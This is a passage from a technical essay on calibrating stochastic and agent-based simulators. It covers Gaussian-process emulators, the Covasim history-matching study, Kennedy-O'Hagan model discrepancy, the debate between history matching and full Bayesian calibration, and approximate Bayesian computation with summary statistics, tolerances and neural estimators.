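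Noise also often varies across parameter space (heteroskedasticity). Runs of a simulated population are much alike when births and deaths are rare but diverge widely when both are frequent. A single nugget would overstate the noise where it is low and understate it where it is high. Binois and colleagues fit a second Gaussian process to the logarithm of the noise variance, which keeps the predicted variance positive, and estimate the two processes together. *Fully Bayesian Sequential Design for Heteroscedastic Stochastic Simulations* (2025) uses the same two-process structure to choose new settings and the number of replicates. The Bayes linear version first emulates the variance among replicates as another output, then uses the result to build a better emulator of the mean.

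A historical record is a single course of events, like one run of the simulator, so the implausibility has to allow for the spread between runs. An emulator of the variance estimates that spread. When the spread is skewed, a modeller can instead emulate quantiles, such as the 5th and 95th percentiles of the replicates, and check whether the observation falls between them. This takes more replicates, because with twenty runs the 95th percentile depends on the one or two highest values.

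### The Covasim study

*Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods together to Covasim, an agent-based model of COVID-19 that has informed policy in over a dozen countries. Its version of the model uses 225,000 agents to represent the 2.25 million residents of King County, the area around Seattle, and one run takes about 30 seconds.

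Four parameters were uncertain: the transmission rate per contact, the reduction in transmission at work and in the community from 23 March 2020, the corresponding reduction in care homes, and how much more likely people with symptoms were to get tested. The team tried 40 values of each, giving 2,560,000 combinations. Running Covasim once for each combination would have taken nearly two and a half years, but the emulators took minutes.

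The first wave used a maximin Latin hypercube of 50 settings with 25 replicates each, and later waves used 50 new settings with 20 replicates each. The team also tried more settings with fewer replicates, but 20 replicates gave more reliable estimates of the variance. The emulators were Gaussian processes whose noise variance could differ between settings, and they predicted diagnoses, deaths and active infections on selected dates.

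| Wave | Outputs compared | Cutoff | Combinations left | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3.0 | 184,974 | 7.23% |
| 2 | 10 | 3.0 | 142,813 | 5.58% |
| 3 | 10 | 2.7 | 54,848 | 2.14% |
| 4 | 11 | 2.5 | 21,114 | 0.82% |

The later reduction came partly from better emulators and partly from the team's tighter cutoff. At a cutoff of 2.5, the 95% guarantee for errors with a single-peaked distribution falls to 92.9%.

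The surviving combinations showed a clear trade-off, in which a higher transmission rate required lower transmission at work and in the community. The care-home parameter showed no such pattern, which is unsurprising because care homes accounted for about 1% of transmissions or less in the original study.

The team then fitted two new emulators to the daily series of diagnoses and deaths and applied approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps parameter values whose simulated output is close enough to the data. It drew 10,000 samples using only the emulators. To test them, it ran Covasim itself at 50 of the samples with new random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). The runs matched the recorded diagnoses and deaths, but active infections were harder to fit.

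The whole calibration took 5,300 runs, or about 44 hours of computing if run one after another. The original calibration by Kerr and colleagues in 2021 took over 100,000 runs and nearly 35 days, but it had a different aim. Kerr and colleagues wanted a library of individual runs that matched the data, each with its own combination of parameter values and random seed, and found 15,092 of them. O'Gara and colleagues wanted parameter values that work on average across seeds, which are more useful for forecasting and take fewer runs to find.

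The final posterior is probably too narrow because the team used the same epidemic data twice. They centred the second stage's bell-shaped prior on the average of the parameter combinations that had survived comparison with those data, then used the data again to fit that stage.

### What assuming a perfect model does to the result

O'Gara and colleagues assumed no observation error. They also assumed no model discrepancy, because many of the original runs had matched the data, but they acknowledge that allowing for it would rule out fewer points. The two-coupling example illustrates the size of this effect. The observation is again E = 12.5, a and b are both unknown, and the cutoff is 3.

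| Emulator's standard deviation | Share of the square kept, with discrepancy 1.5 and observation error 1 | Share kept, with both zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 6% |

When the modeller allows for discrepancy, improving the emulator still barely changes the region. Without that allowance, the region keeps shrinking towards the curve ab = 0.2 as the emulator improves, even if the model is poor. Suppose the model's output is 2 points too high at the right parameter values, so that it gives 14.5 there. If the emulator standard deviation of 0.5 is the only allowance, the implausibility is 4 and the right values are ruled out. Including the other allowances lowers it to 1.07, so the right values are kept.

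In the Covasim calibration, the spread between runs may limit how far the parameter space shrinks, because the team divided by the variance that the emulator predicts for the model's output. That variance does not allow for systematic error in Covasim. If Covasim had a discrepancy as large as the emulator's standard deviation, the last wave should have kept points out to about 3.5 on the team's scale, instead of 2.5.

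There are signs of such an error. When the team ran the calibrated model past the end of the stay-at-home order, infections spiked and diagnoses then fell quickly, and the original study's runs followed the data more closely. The team also expected the testing parameter to absorb any under-reporting of cases, so an error in the data could make that parameter's value wrong. The 0.82% is best read as the share that would remain if Covasim were right on average. The many original runs that matched the data are weak evidence that it is, because a flawed model can also match in some of 100,000 attempts.

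### Where emulators fail

**Sharp thresholds.** A smooth emulator spreads a sudden change over the gap between runs. In the two-coupling example with b = 0.95, E is 10 at a = 0, 19 at a = 0.5 and 200 at a = 1. An emulator trained only at a = 0 and a = 1, with the average of those two outputs as its mean function, would predict 105 at a = 0.5. Emulating 1/E solves the problem here, because 1/E = (1 − 0.95a)/10 is a straight line that a regression fits exactly. If the output jumps, as when a government either survives or falls, no transformation removes the jump. The modeller then needs separate emulators on either side of it and enough runs to find where it is.

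**Two possible outcomes at the same parameters.** Suppose half the runs at some setting end with 5 points of lost influence and half with 45. The average is 25, which no run ever produces. With 100 replicates, an emulator could estimate that average to within about 2 points. If the real society lost 45 points, an implausibility based on the average alone would be 10, and history matching would discard a setting that produces the observed history half the time. Including the 20-point spread between runs lowers the implausibility to about 1, but then an observation of 25 would look like a perfect match. Iskauskas and colleagues suggest emulating the two outcomes separately. A model of gradual disempowerment in which some societies recover and others do not would need these separate emulators, plus one for the probability of each outcome.

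**Many parameters.** The HIV simulator has 22 inputs, so its parameter space has about 4.2 million corners, and nearly all of that space lay far from the 220 settings in the first wave. Emulators can still work if each output depends on only a few inputs. Otherwise, the modeller has to know where the interesting behaviour is likely to be and put runs there. In later waves, if the surviving region is tiny or in separate pieces, the software that proposes new runs can miss part of it.

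### Recent alternatives

Robertson, Safta and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Calibration for Stochastic Agent-Based Models in Epidemiology with Stein Variational Inference*, also used a Gaussian process, but searched with it differently. Their simulator, CityCOVID, moves about 2.6 million simulated Chicago residents between 1.3 million places hour by hour. Stein variational inference starts with a set of parameter guesses and moves them all towards higher posterior probability, while a repulsion term stops them from collapsing onto one point. This requires the direction in which the probability rises, which is very hard to get from an agent-based model but easy to get from a Gaussian process.

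The team trained the emulator on 700 settings, each averaged over 50 random seeds. In cross-validation, its median error for daily hospitalisations and deaths was 2.5%. Calibration with 200 particles and ten different starts took about 45 minutes on a laptop. The resulting forecasts scored about as well as those from Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard sampling method. The posteriors were wider, partly because the team fixed the size of the data errors in advance, whereas Markov chain Monte Carlo estimated it.

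Markov chain Monte Carlo also found several peaks, a day apart, in the posterior for the time of the first infections. CityCOVID introduces infections only at the start of a day, so the hour makes no difference. The Stein method largely smoothed these peaks away. It also needed some tuning, because particles that come too close together can fly apart.

The emulator speeds up only the search. Training it still took 35,000 runs of CityCOVID, and a city health department using this method would have to do those runs too. Averaging over seeds also left out the differences between runs, so the department's forecasts would understate the role of chance.

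*Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) focuses on choosing where to run the simulator. It pairs emulators with two search methods, one modelled on natural selection and one on flocking, whereas most studies of agent-based models fit the emulator once to a fixed batch of runs and then search it without updating it. The paper compares linear, kernel, tree-based and neural-network emulators on a model of asset prices and a model of economic growth. It still looks for a single best fit rather than the full set of acceptable values that history matching looks for.

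Almost any machine-learning model can serve as an emulator, but *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) lists only some as providing their own uncertainty estimates, including Gaussian processes, random forests and certain transformer-based predictors. For history matching, an emulator without them would need an error estimate from held-out runs. Otherwise the modeller would be treating the emulator's variance as zero, and would discard settings in regions where the simulator had hardly been run.

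## Full Bayesian calibration compared with ruling out

Full Bayesian calibration returns a probability distribution over parameter values instead of a region, but it requires more assumptions. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter on slow simulators, treats the model that Kennedy and O'Hagan published in 2001 as the standard version and describes history matching as a popular and more hands-on alternative.

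### The Kennedy and O'Hagan model

The model splits each observation into three parts:

z_i = η(x_i, θ) + δ(x_i) + ε_i

Here z_i is an observation made under conditions x_i, such as a date or a place. η(x_i, θ) is the simulator's output under those conditions with its parameters at their best values θ, δ(x_i) is the model discrepancy, and ε_i is measurement error.

History matching usually describes the discrepancy by its variance alone. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as an unknown curve, because a simulator can be nearly right under some conditions and badly wrong under others. They give the curve a Gaussian process prior centred on zero, and a second Gaussian process can approximate a slow simulator. Calibration then gives a joint posterior for the parameters, the discrepancy curve and, if it is also unknown, the size of the measurement error.

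### What the probabilities are for

In the two-coupling example, the observation was E = 12.5 and the combined standard deviation was 1.87. Suppose the errors are normal and a second shock of 10 points is coming. According to the model, the economy will lose more than 15 points from this shock if ab is above one third.

The probability that ab is above one third is 30% under the prior and about 3% under the posterior. History matching on E alone kept about 81% of the square, and ab is above one third in 13% of the area it kept. That 13% is a share of an area, not a probability, because history matching does not estimate which surviving values are more likely.

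This difference can change a decision. If a safeguard costs £1 million and would prevent a £20 million loss whenever ab is above one third, the expected saving under the posterior is about £0.7 million, so the safeguard is not worth buying. Someone who mistook the 13% for a probability would expect to save £2.7 million and would buy it.

Vernon, in *Bayesian Statistics Applied to Complex Models of Physical Systems*, counts this direct use in decision theory among the main advantages of a posterior. He adds that anyone who wants posterior probabilities has to specify prior probabilities. The 3% here depends on the uniform prior and the thin tails of the normal distribution.

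### Why parameters and discrepancy can trade off

The observation E = 12.5 fits ab = 0.2 with no discrepancy, ab = 0 with a discrepancy of +2.5 points, and ab = 0.5 with a discrepancy of −7.5 points. The data constrain only the sum of the simulator output and the discrepancy, so the split between them depends on the prior.

More observations do not solve the problem. O'Hagan (2015) points out in *Inverting an Imperfect Model* that unlimited data would reveal the real curve exactly, within the range of the data, but still leave θ undetermined. For any θ, some discrepancy curve accounts for the difference between the model and reality.

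Predictions are less affected, because they need only the sum of the simulator output and the discrepancy. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) notes that the method can give unreasonable parameter values, while its predictions of the physical response are more robust.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this trade-off with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator is a straight line, work = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction. The true value of β is 0.65, but friction takes a growing share as effort rises, so the machine's output is 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x). At an effort of 4, the simulator with β = 0.65 gives 2.6, while the machine gives 2.17.

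In an example from O'Hagan's lecture, the modeller ignores the discrepancy and fits the line to noisy observations. The table gives the resulting estimate of β, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
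| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the last column, the true value lies about five standard deviations from the estimate with 11 observations and about 17 with 91, because the extra data narrowed the uncertainty around a wrong value. The best-fitting value also depends on where the observations lie, so a line that fits one range will predict poorly in another. With β = 0.565, the simulator predicts 5.65 at an effort of 10, but the real machine gives 4.33.

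Adding a discrepancy with a weak prior, a Gaussian process centred on zero, made the posterior for β much wider. More data no longer made the posterior worse, but it still missed 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, inside the range of the data, were correct and improved with more data. At an effort of 6, extra observations did not help, because they all came from efforts below 4.

Calibration recovered the true value only when the prior described how the simulator goes wrong. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero and flat at zero effort, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. An engineer who knew about friction, but not its size, could have specified roughly this in advance. They argue on theoretical grounds that their findings are typical of learning about physical parameters from imperfect models. In the simple machine, including a discrepancy term helped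 to prevent biased estimates only when the prior was realistic, which qualifies the general claim in the review *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) that including one helps.

*Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) argues that conditions on the slope of the discrepancy are hard to obtain, and proposes the less demanding condition of fixing its total over some range of effort. If that total is zero between efforts of 0.2 and 4, the estimate of β is about 0.57. If it is zero only between 0.2 and 1, where friction is slight, the estimate is about 0.63. Recovering 0.65 from the full range requires a total of −0.6035, which a modeller could calculate only by knowing the real curve.

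L2 calibration, which *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) develops, defines the right parameter value as the one that brings the simulator closest to reality on average. That value is unique for a given range of inputs, but it changes with the range. For the machine, it is 0.565 over efforts from 0.1 to 4 and 0.529 over efforts from 2 to 6, so it is not the efficiency an engineer wants to know. The problem is still open, and *Model Error Embedding with Orthogonal Gaussian Processes* (2026) is one of the latest attempts to solve it.

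O'Hagan's second example is closer to a forecast about society. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. Its real temperature peaks at 12.2 at time 2.2. A modeller who ignores the discrepancy and calibrates on 91 observations from times 0.1 to 1 gets a peak of 19.4 (standard deviation 1.6) at time 5.0 (standard deviation 0.5). Calibrating on observations up to time 4, which include the peak, gives a peak of 11.9 at time 2.5. A model of gradual disempowerment would have to rely on data from the early part of the curve.

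### The case for ruling out first

The machine's efficiency is a property of a real object, but Goldstein points out in *Bayes linear strategies for emulation and history matching for complex computer models* that many parameters exist only inside a model, and that different values may suit different outputs. History matching is used to find which values are compatible with the record, without assuming that one of them is true, so he says it is not a calibration method.

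Vernon, Goldstein and Bower (2010) give the same reason in *Rejoinder* to defend their work on Galform, the galaxy simulator. They write that as Galform develops, its parameters will change meaning and some will disappear. The coupling strengths in a model of society are more like Galform's parameters than like the efficiency of a machine, because nobody can measure "how much the economy moves politics" without first deciding how to model both.

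History matching also requires less from the modeller, who needs to specify only means and variances. Vernon and colleagues prefer a few judgements that an expert can defend to many distributions chosen for mathematical convenience. For the simple machine, a modeller observing the work done at an effort of 4 would keep the true β as long as the combined standard deviation was at least 0.15. Choosing that standard deviation requires a rough idea of how large friction might be, but not of how it grows with effort. A modeller who assumed 0.1 would still have discarded the true β.

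The third argument concerns models that cannot fit the data. Challenor, in *History Matching for Inverse Modelling in Physical and Biological Systems*, warns that ordinary calibration returns the parameter values closest to the data, however far away they are, with apparently increasing certainty. In the two-coupling example, an observation of E = 4 left no parameter values in the region. Bayesian calibration with normal errors and the same combined standard deviation would instead put about 95% of the posterior probability on ab below 0.1, compared with 33% in the prior. A reader would conclude that the feedback loop hardly exists, when the real reason might be a strong loop with a negative link, which the prior excluded. A careful Bayesian would notice that even the best value misses the observation by 3.2 standard deviations, but the posterior alone does not show this.

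Challenor's team compared a heart model with scans of one healthy patient and one with diastolic heart failure, a condition that stiffens the heart. The team first assumed no discrepancy between the model and the real heart, and this ruled out every parameter setting. With a more reasonable discrepancy, 25% of parameter space remained after the first wave, 6% after the second and 5% after the third. The final regions for the two patients did not overlap, which might one day help with diagnosis, though Challenor says the work needs more patients. Because the team chose the second discrepancy after seeing the first one fail, the later match is weaker evidence for the heart model than a match on the first attempt would have been.

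### Objections and replies

In a comment on the galaxy study, the statisticians Earl Lawrence and David Higdon ran a full Bayesian calibration on 1,414 runs from its second wave. Their posterior was narrower than the region that history matching had not ruled out, and its high-probability area left out several runs that matched the observations. In their rejoinder, Vernon and colleagues called this too aggressive, but admitted that the comparison was uneven. Lawrence and Higdon had fixed three numbers that describe the discrepancy, whereas the history match discarded a point only if it failed for every value the expert allowed. A high-probability area can also legitimately leave out some acceptable runs, so the episode mainly shows how much a result can depend on the treatment of the discrepancy.

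David van Dyk argued that the implausibility measure is just a likelihood. Vernon and colleagues replied that the two behave differently where the emulator is uncertain. Suppose the emulator predicts the observed value, 12.5, exactly at two settings, with a combined standard deviation of 1.87 at the first and 5 at the second. Both settings have an implausibility of zero, but a normal likelihood favours the first by a factor of 2.7, so a posterior gives less weight to regions where the simulator has hardly been run.

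The 95% level behind the three-standard-deviation rule is a convention. In the two-coupling example, lowering the cutoff from 3 to 2 would increase the discarded share of the square from 19% to 25%. Vernon and colleagues reply that they tested how much their results depended on the cutoff, and that anyone willing to assume normal errors can use 2.

Moving the cutoff after seeing the results does more damage. In a history match, raising it until some runs pass would remove the method's ability to reject a simulator. The *Discussion* in the mogp-emulator software manual describes this procedure, but for the separate task of roughly estimating the discrepancy. Vernon and colleagues would instead widen the discrepancy and report how much widening was needed, as a measure of the model's inadequacy.

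**History matching assigns no probabilities to the values inside the surviving region.** Vernon and colleagues say this is deliberate. Goldstein argues that the region still supports decisions, because a planner can look for the strategy that is safest across all the surviving values. That works well if one option is acceptable everywhere in the region. If the choice depends on how likely the worst values are, as with the £1 million safeguard, the planner needs a posterior.

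**The largest implausibility ignores correlation between outputs.** Suppose that the errors in E and P have a correlation of 0.8. One society's predictions are 1.5 standard deviations too high on both outputs, and another's are 1.5 too high on E and 1.5 too low on P. Both societies survive because each has a largest implausibility of 1.5. With normal errors, a mismatch at least as bad as the first has a probability of 29%, and one at least as bad as the second has a probability of about 1 in 77,000. A multivariate implausibility, which takes the correlation into account, would distinguish them.

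Vernon and colleagues reply that the multivariate measure needs an accurate joint emulator and a full set of correlations for the discrepancy, and that experts find these correlations hard to supply. They therefore save the measure for a later wave. This is sensible, but it does not help a modeller who never obtains the correlations.

### Choosing a method, and using both

The choice depends on what the modeller can defend about the discrepancy, and on what the decision needs.

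| What the modeller can defend | What the decision needs | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| The rough size of the discrepancy | A range of outcomes, or an option that is acceptable across that range | History matching |
| Its rough size and smoothness | Predictions under conditions like those in the data | Full calibration with a weak prior, ignoring the parameter estimates |
| Its shape within the range of the data | The value of a parameter that exists in the real world | Full calibration with an informative prior |
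| Its shape beyond the data as well | Probabilities for new conditions | Full calibration with an informative prior |

If the modeller cannot justify even a rough size for the discrepancy between simulator and reality, neither full Bayesian calibration nor history matching is safe. History matching also has no advantage in forecasting new conditions, because its forecasts are simulator runs at the parameter values it has not ruled out, and they omit any discrepancy that arises under those conditions.

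Someone modelling gradual disempowerment might try to specify the shape of the discrepancy. If the simulator leaves out protest and organised resistance, it probably overstates large losses of influence, much as the simple machine's line overstates the work done at high effort. But critics and defenders of the hypothesis disagree about whether resistance grows as losses mount. Putting that assumption into the prior would fix the answer before the data could be used to find it.

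When the conditions for full calibration hold, Goldstein, Challenor, and Vernon and colleagues recommend history matching first, then calibrating within the region that remains. The likelihood of a complicated simulator often has several separate peaks, and sampling algorithms can miss some of them. Ruling out implausible parameter values first makes the search more reliable.

The first stage discards little posterior probability if the variances are sound. In the example, history matching removes 19% of the square, which contains only about 0.03% of the posterior probability. The second stage should keep the original prior within the surviving region. The Covasim team instead centred a new prior on the survivors and so counted the same data twice. *Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) combines history matching with importance sampling, which draws parameter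 values from a convenient distribution and reweights them to represent the posterior.

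## Approximate Bayesian computation: summary statistics and tolerances

Full Bayesian calibration requires a likelihood or a statistical substitute for one, whereas approximate Bayesian computation requires only a simulator that researchers can run many times. The Covasim team used approximate Bayesian computation for the last stage of their calibration.

### The rejection algorithm

The simplest version works as follows.

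1. Draw parameter values from the prior.
2. Run the simulator once with those values.
3. Reduce the output to a few summary statistics, such as the height and date of an epidemic's peak, and measure their distance from the same statistics in the observed data.
4. Keep the parameter values if the distance is no larger than the tolerance ε, and otherwise discard them.
5. Repeat until the sample is large enough.

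Since a run at θ passes step 4 with a certain probability, the algorithm keeps each θ in proportion to

π(θ) × Pr(distance ≤ ε | θ),

where π(θ) is the prior. The chance of landing within the tolerance takes the place of the likelihood in Bayes' theorem. Frazier, Martin and colleagues (2016), in *Asymptotic Properties of Approximate Bayesian Computation*, state the result exactly: the algorithm samples from the posterior given that the simulated summaries lie within ε of the observed ones. With a huge tolerance this is just the prior. As the tolerance approaches zero, it becomes the posterior given the observed summaries, which can still differ from the posterior given all the data.

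The errors are easy to see with the coin that came up heads seven times in ten tosses, for which the exact posterior probability of being bent is 69%.

| Summary statistic | Tolerance | Share of bent coins among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 0 | 69% |
| Number of heads | 1 | 66% |
| Number of heads | 10 | 50% |
| Result of the first toss (heads) | 0 | 58% |

The second and third rows are wrong because of the tolerance, and the last is wrong because the summary ignores nine of the tosses. Using a finite number of simulations adds more error. With 1,000 simulated coins and a tolerance of zero, the algorithm keeps about 190, so its estimate of the 69% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

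More computing reduces the errors from the tolerance and from the number of runs, but it does not remove the error from a poor summary statistic. For a fixed number of runs, a smaller tolerance leaves fewer accepted runs.

### The two-coupling example

In the two-coupling example, E = 10 / (1 − ab) and P = aE. The observed values are E = 12.5 and P = 6.25, and the prior on (a, b) is uniform over the unit square. Suppose the algorithm accepts a society only if each summary it uses is within the tolerance of the observed value.

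| Summaries | Tolerance | Share of the square accepted | Accepted values of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.25 | 27% | 0.11 to 1 |
| E | 0.25 | 5% | 0.18 to 1 |
| E and P | 1.25 | 6.6% | 0.36 to 0.67 |
| E and P | 0.25 | 0.26% | 0.47 to 0.53 |

Tightening the tolerance on E from 1.25 to 0.25 takes about five times as many runs for each accepted society and hardly narrows the range of a. Adding P at the loose tolerance takes slightly fewer runs than that and narrows the range of a much more. Even at a tolerance of zero, E alone would allow any a from 0.2 to 1 and any political loss from 2.5 to 12.5 points, so a tighter tolerance cannot make up for a missing summary.

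Because this simulator has no randomness, the accepted values are spread evenly over a region, much as in history matching. A tolerance of 5.61 on E would accept the same 81% of the square that history matching kept. The tolerance can therefore stand for observation error and model discrepancy. Kelly, Warne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that rejection sampling is exact if the true error is uniform within the tolerance, but that real errors are unlikely to have that shape, since researchers usually choose the tolerance for convenience.

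*Simulation-based inference in agent-based models using spatio-temporal summary statistics* (Dignum, Choudhary and Lees, 2025) reports the same ambiguity in Thomas Schelling's agent-based model of residential segregation. In this model, households of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The groups stay mixed if households are content with 10% similar neighbours, because nobody needs to move. They also stay mixed if households demand 80%, because hardly anyone is ever content and households keep moving at random.

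The final level of segregation is therefore about the same in both cases. Estimates based on it alone often had two peaks, one near each end of the range. Measuring segregation at five times, or at five neighbourhood sizes, did not reliably remove the false peak, but using all 25 combinations of time and size did. Dignum and colleagues suggest that the total number of moves might have separated the two cases, since it would be low in one and high in the other. Thinking of that summary requires understanding how the model works.

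### Choosing the summaries

Using every available statistic works poorly because each added statistic makes a run less likely to match the data closely on all of them, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Prangle, 2015) cites a result that, for a well-tuned algorithm with many runs, the mean squared error falls in proportion to n^(−4/(q+4)), where n is the number of runs and q the number of summaries. Cutting that error to a tenth takes about 18 times as many runs with one summary, 3,200 times as many with ten, and 18 million times as many with 25.

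Ideally, the summary statistics would be a small set of sufficient statistics, which give the same posterior as the full data whatever the prior. The number of heads is sufficient for the coin, because the order of the tosses gives no information about the bias. But Prangle cites a theorem that, for independent observations, only one class of models, the exponential family, has sufficient statistics whose number does not grow with the sample. Those models generally have a usable likelihood, so they don't need approximate Bayesian computation. Users of other models have to accept some loss of information, which can do even more harm when they are comparing rival models.

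One approach is to select a subset of candidate statistics. Joyce and Marjoram add or remove one candidate at a time and check whether the posterior changes by more than chance would explain. Nunes and Balding choose the subset that gives the most concentrated posterior. Prangle notes that a narrower posterior is not always better, since surprising data can rightly make the posterior wider than the prior.

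Nunes and Balding therefore add a second stage, in which they simulate data sets similar to the observed one, with known parameters, and choose the subset of statistics that recovers those parameters best. Prangle calls this close to a gold standard, but computationally demanding. Ten candidate statistics have 1,023 possible subsets, and each needs its own analysis, although the analyses can share simulator runs. The chosen statistics are easy to interpret, which helps a historian judge whether they are the right ones.

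*Constructing Summary Statistics for Approximate Bayesian Computation* (Fearnhead and Prangle, 2010) shows that, for estimating parameters accurately, the best summaries are the posterior means of the parameters, one for each. These are unknown before calibration, so the researchers run an extra set of simulations, fit a regression that predicts each parameter from features of the data, and use the predictions as summaries. According to *Discussions on Fernhead and Prangle (2012)* (2012), these summaries amount to Bayes linear estimates of the posterior means, so they use the same means and variances as Bayes linear emulators.

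In the two-coupling example, the right summaries are P/E for a and (E − 10)/P for b. A regression on E and P alone would only approximate these, so adding ratios to the features should help. If the data contain only E, the method gives a posterior mean for a of 0.50, but the accepted values still run from 0.2 to 1 because no transformation of E contains information about P. Frazier and colleagues also show that, once the original statistics are fixed, this second stage does not make the estimates more precise in large samples. It reduces simulation error by leaving fewer numbers to match.

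Neural networks can produce summary statistics without a list of features. In *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models*, Zhang, Li and Tang (2026) train a network to predict the parameters from a series of simulated prices and use eight of its internal values as summaries. However, it is hard to tell what those eight values measure.

### Scaling the distance

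The distance has to combine summaries measured in different units. Suppose a researcher records economic loss in points but political loss as a fraction, so that a political loss of 6.25 points becomes 0.0625. With a tolerance of 0.25 on the straight-line distance, nearly every society that matches E will pass, whatever its political loss.

Researchers often divide each difference by the standard deviation of that summary across runs from the prior. Even this fails in the example, because the product ab can come arbitrarily close to 1, where E grows without limit, and the prior standard deviation of E is infinite. Any estimate of it from a batch of runs would depend mostly on the one or two most extreme runs.

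In *A Thermodynamic Approach to Approximate Bayesian Computation with Multiple Summary Statistics*, Albert, Ulzega and colleagues (2026) replace each difference between a simulated and an observed summary with the share of prior runs that came closer to the observation. A miss of 1.25 points on E then counts as 0.27 and a miss of 0.25 points as 0.05, and a few extreme runs have little effect on the scale. One version of their algorithm also gives every summary its own tolerance, so the tolerance can fall quickly for summaries that respond strongly to the parameters, even if it falls slowly for those that are mostly noise.

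### How small the tolerance has to be

Researchers rarely choose ε directly. They run the simulator a fixed number of times and keep the closest 1% of runs, for example, or the closest 10%, as Dignum and colleagues did. The tolerance is then the largest distance among the runs they keep.

Frazier and colleagues worked out how small the tolerance has to be when the observed record is long. Random variation in the summaries shrinks as the record lengthens, in proportion to 1/√T for an average of T independent observations. The result depends on how the tolerance compares with that variation.

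| Tolerance | Posterior | How often a 95% interval contains the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger than the random variation | Flat over a region whose size the tolerance sets | Nearly always, because it is too wide |
| About the same size | Not a normal distribution | At some rate other than 95% |
| Much smaller | Normal | 95% of the time |

For a good point estimate, only the square of the tolerance has to be much smaller than the random variation, so the tolerance can be larger than for a trustworthy interval. For example, the average of 10,000 observations with a standard deviation of 1 varies by about 0.01. The tolerance then has to be well below 0.1 for a good point estimate and well below 0.01 for a trustworthy interval.

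The share of runs to keep should shrink as the number of parameters grows. For trustworthy intervals from 100 observations, it should be well below one in a hundred with two parameters and well below one in a million with six. These figures are only orders of magnitude.

Lowering the acceptance rate further than theory requires wastes simulation runs. Frazier and colleagues estimated the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution from 100 observations, keeping 250 runs at each of four acceptance rates that were all low enough according to their theory. The strictest rate takes about 25 million runs and the loosest about 40,000, but the stricter rates gave no better results.

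The theory assumes that the model is correct and that different parameter values lead to different summaries in the long run. With E as the only summary, the example breaks the second assumption, because every pair with ab = 0.2 gives the same E. Modellers of one country's history also have only a short record, so they cannot rely on long-run results.

### Getting more out of each run

Regression adjustment, which Beaumont and colleagues introduced in population genetics in 2002, corrects the accepted parameter values for the mismatch between simulated and observed summaries that the tolerance allowed. The researcher fits a regression of these values on the simulated summaries, then shifts each value by the change the regression predicts when the simulated summaries are replaced with the observed ones.

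In the example with a tolerance of 1.25 on E, the accepted values of ab run from 0.11 to 0.27, and ab rises by about 0.064 for each extra point of E. A society with ab = 0.25 has E = 13.33, which is 0.83 too high, so the adjustment lowers its ab by 0.05 to 0.20. After adjustment, all the accepted values of ab lie between about 0.19 and 0.20. The values of a also move a little but stay widely scattered.

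Sequential Monte Carlo saves runs by lowering the tolerance in stages.

1. Run the rejection algorithm with a loose tolerance.
2. Draw a value from the accepted ones, move it by a small random amount, and run the simulator there.
3. Keep the new value if the run passes a tighter tolerance, and repeat until there are enough.
4. Weight each new value by its prior density divided by the density with which step 2 would have proposed it.
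5. Return to step 2 with a still tighter tolerance, drawing values according to their weights. Stop when the tolerance is small enough or too few runs pass.

The weights are needed because step 2 proposes values already selected for their fit to the data. Without the weights, the algorithm would count the same data several times.

To collect 1,000 societies that match both E and P within 0.25, rejection sampling needs about 390,000 runs. A first stage with a tolerance of 1.25 needs about 15,000. Roughly 4% of the societies it accepts also pass at 0.25, so the second stage needs about 26,000 runs, plus some extra because the random moves take some values out of the accepted region. Together, the two stages need close to a tenth as many runs as rejection sampling. Albert and colleagues caution that if the prior is already narrow, plain rejection may work better than lowering the tolerance in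 stages.

### Synthetic likelihood and neural estimators

Bayesian synthetic likelihood does not use a tolerance. At each parameter value, the researcher runs the simulator many times, computes the mean and covariance of the summaries, and treats the summaries as normally distributed. The normal density at the observed summaries serves as the likelihood in a standard sampling algorithm. Kelly and colleagues report that this method can handle more summaries than approximate Bayesian computation, but each step needs a new batch of runs, and the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of summaries. With 25 summaries, the covariance matrix has 325 separate entries to estimate.

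Like the rejection algorithm, neural posterior estimation draws parameter values from the prior and runs the model once for each. It then trains a neural network that takes summaries as input and returns a probability distribution over the parameters. Training raises the probability that the network gives to the values that produced each set of summaries. Entering the observed summaries gives the approximate posterior. A related method, neural ratio estimation, trains a network to distinguish matching pairs of parameters and summaries from shuffled ones, and computes the posterior from its output.

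Both methods use every run instead of discarding most. They are also amortised, meaning one trained network can analyse new observations without further runs. *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (2026) applies them to a model of jobs and workers. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) tries to save more runs by reusing a trained network on a related problem.

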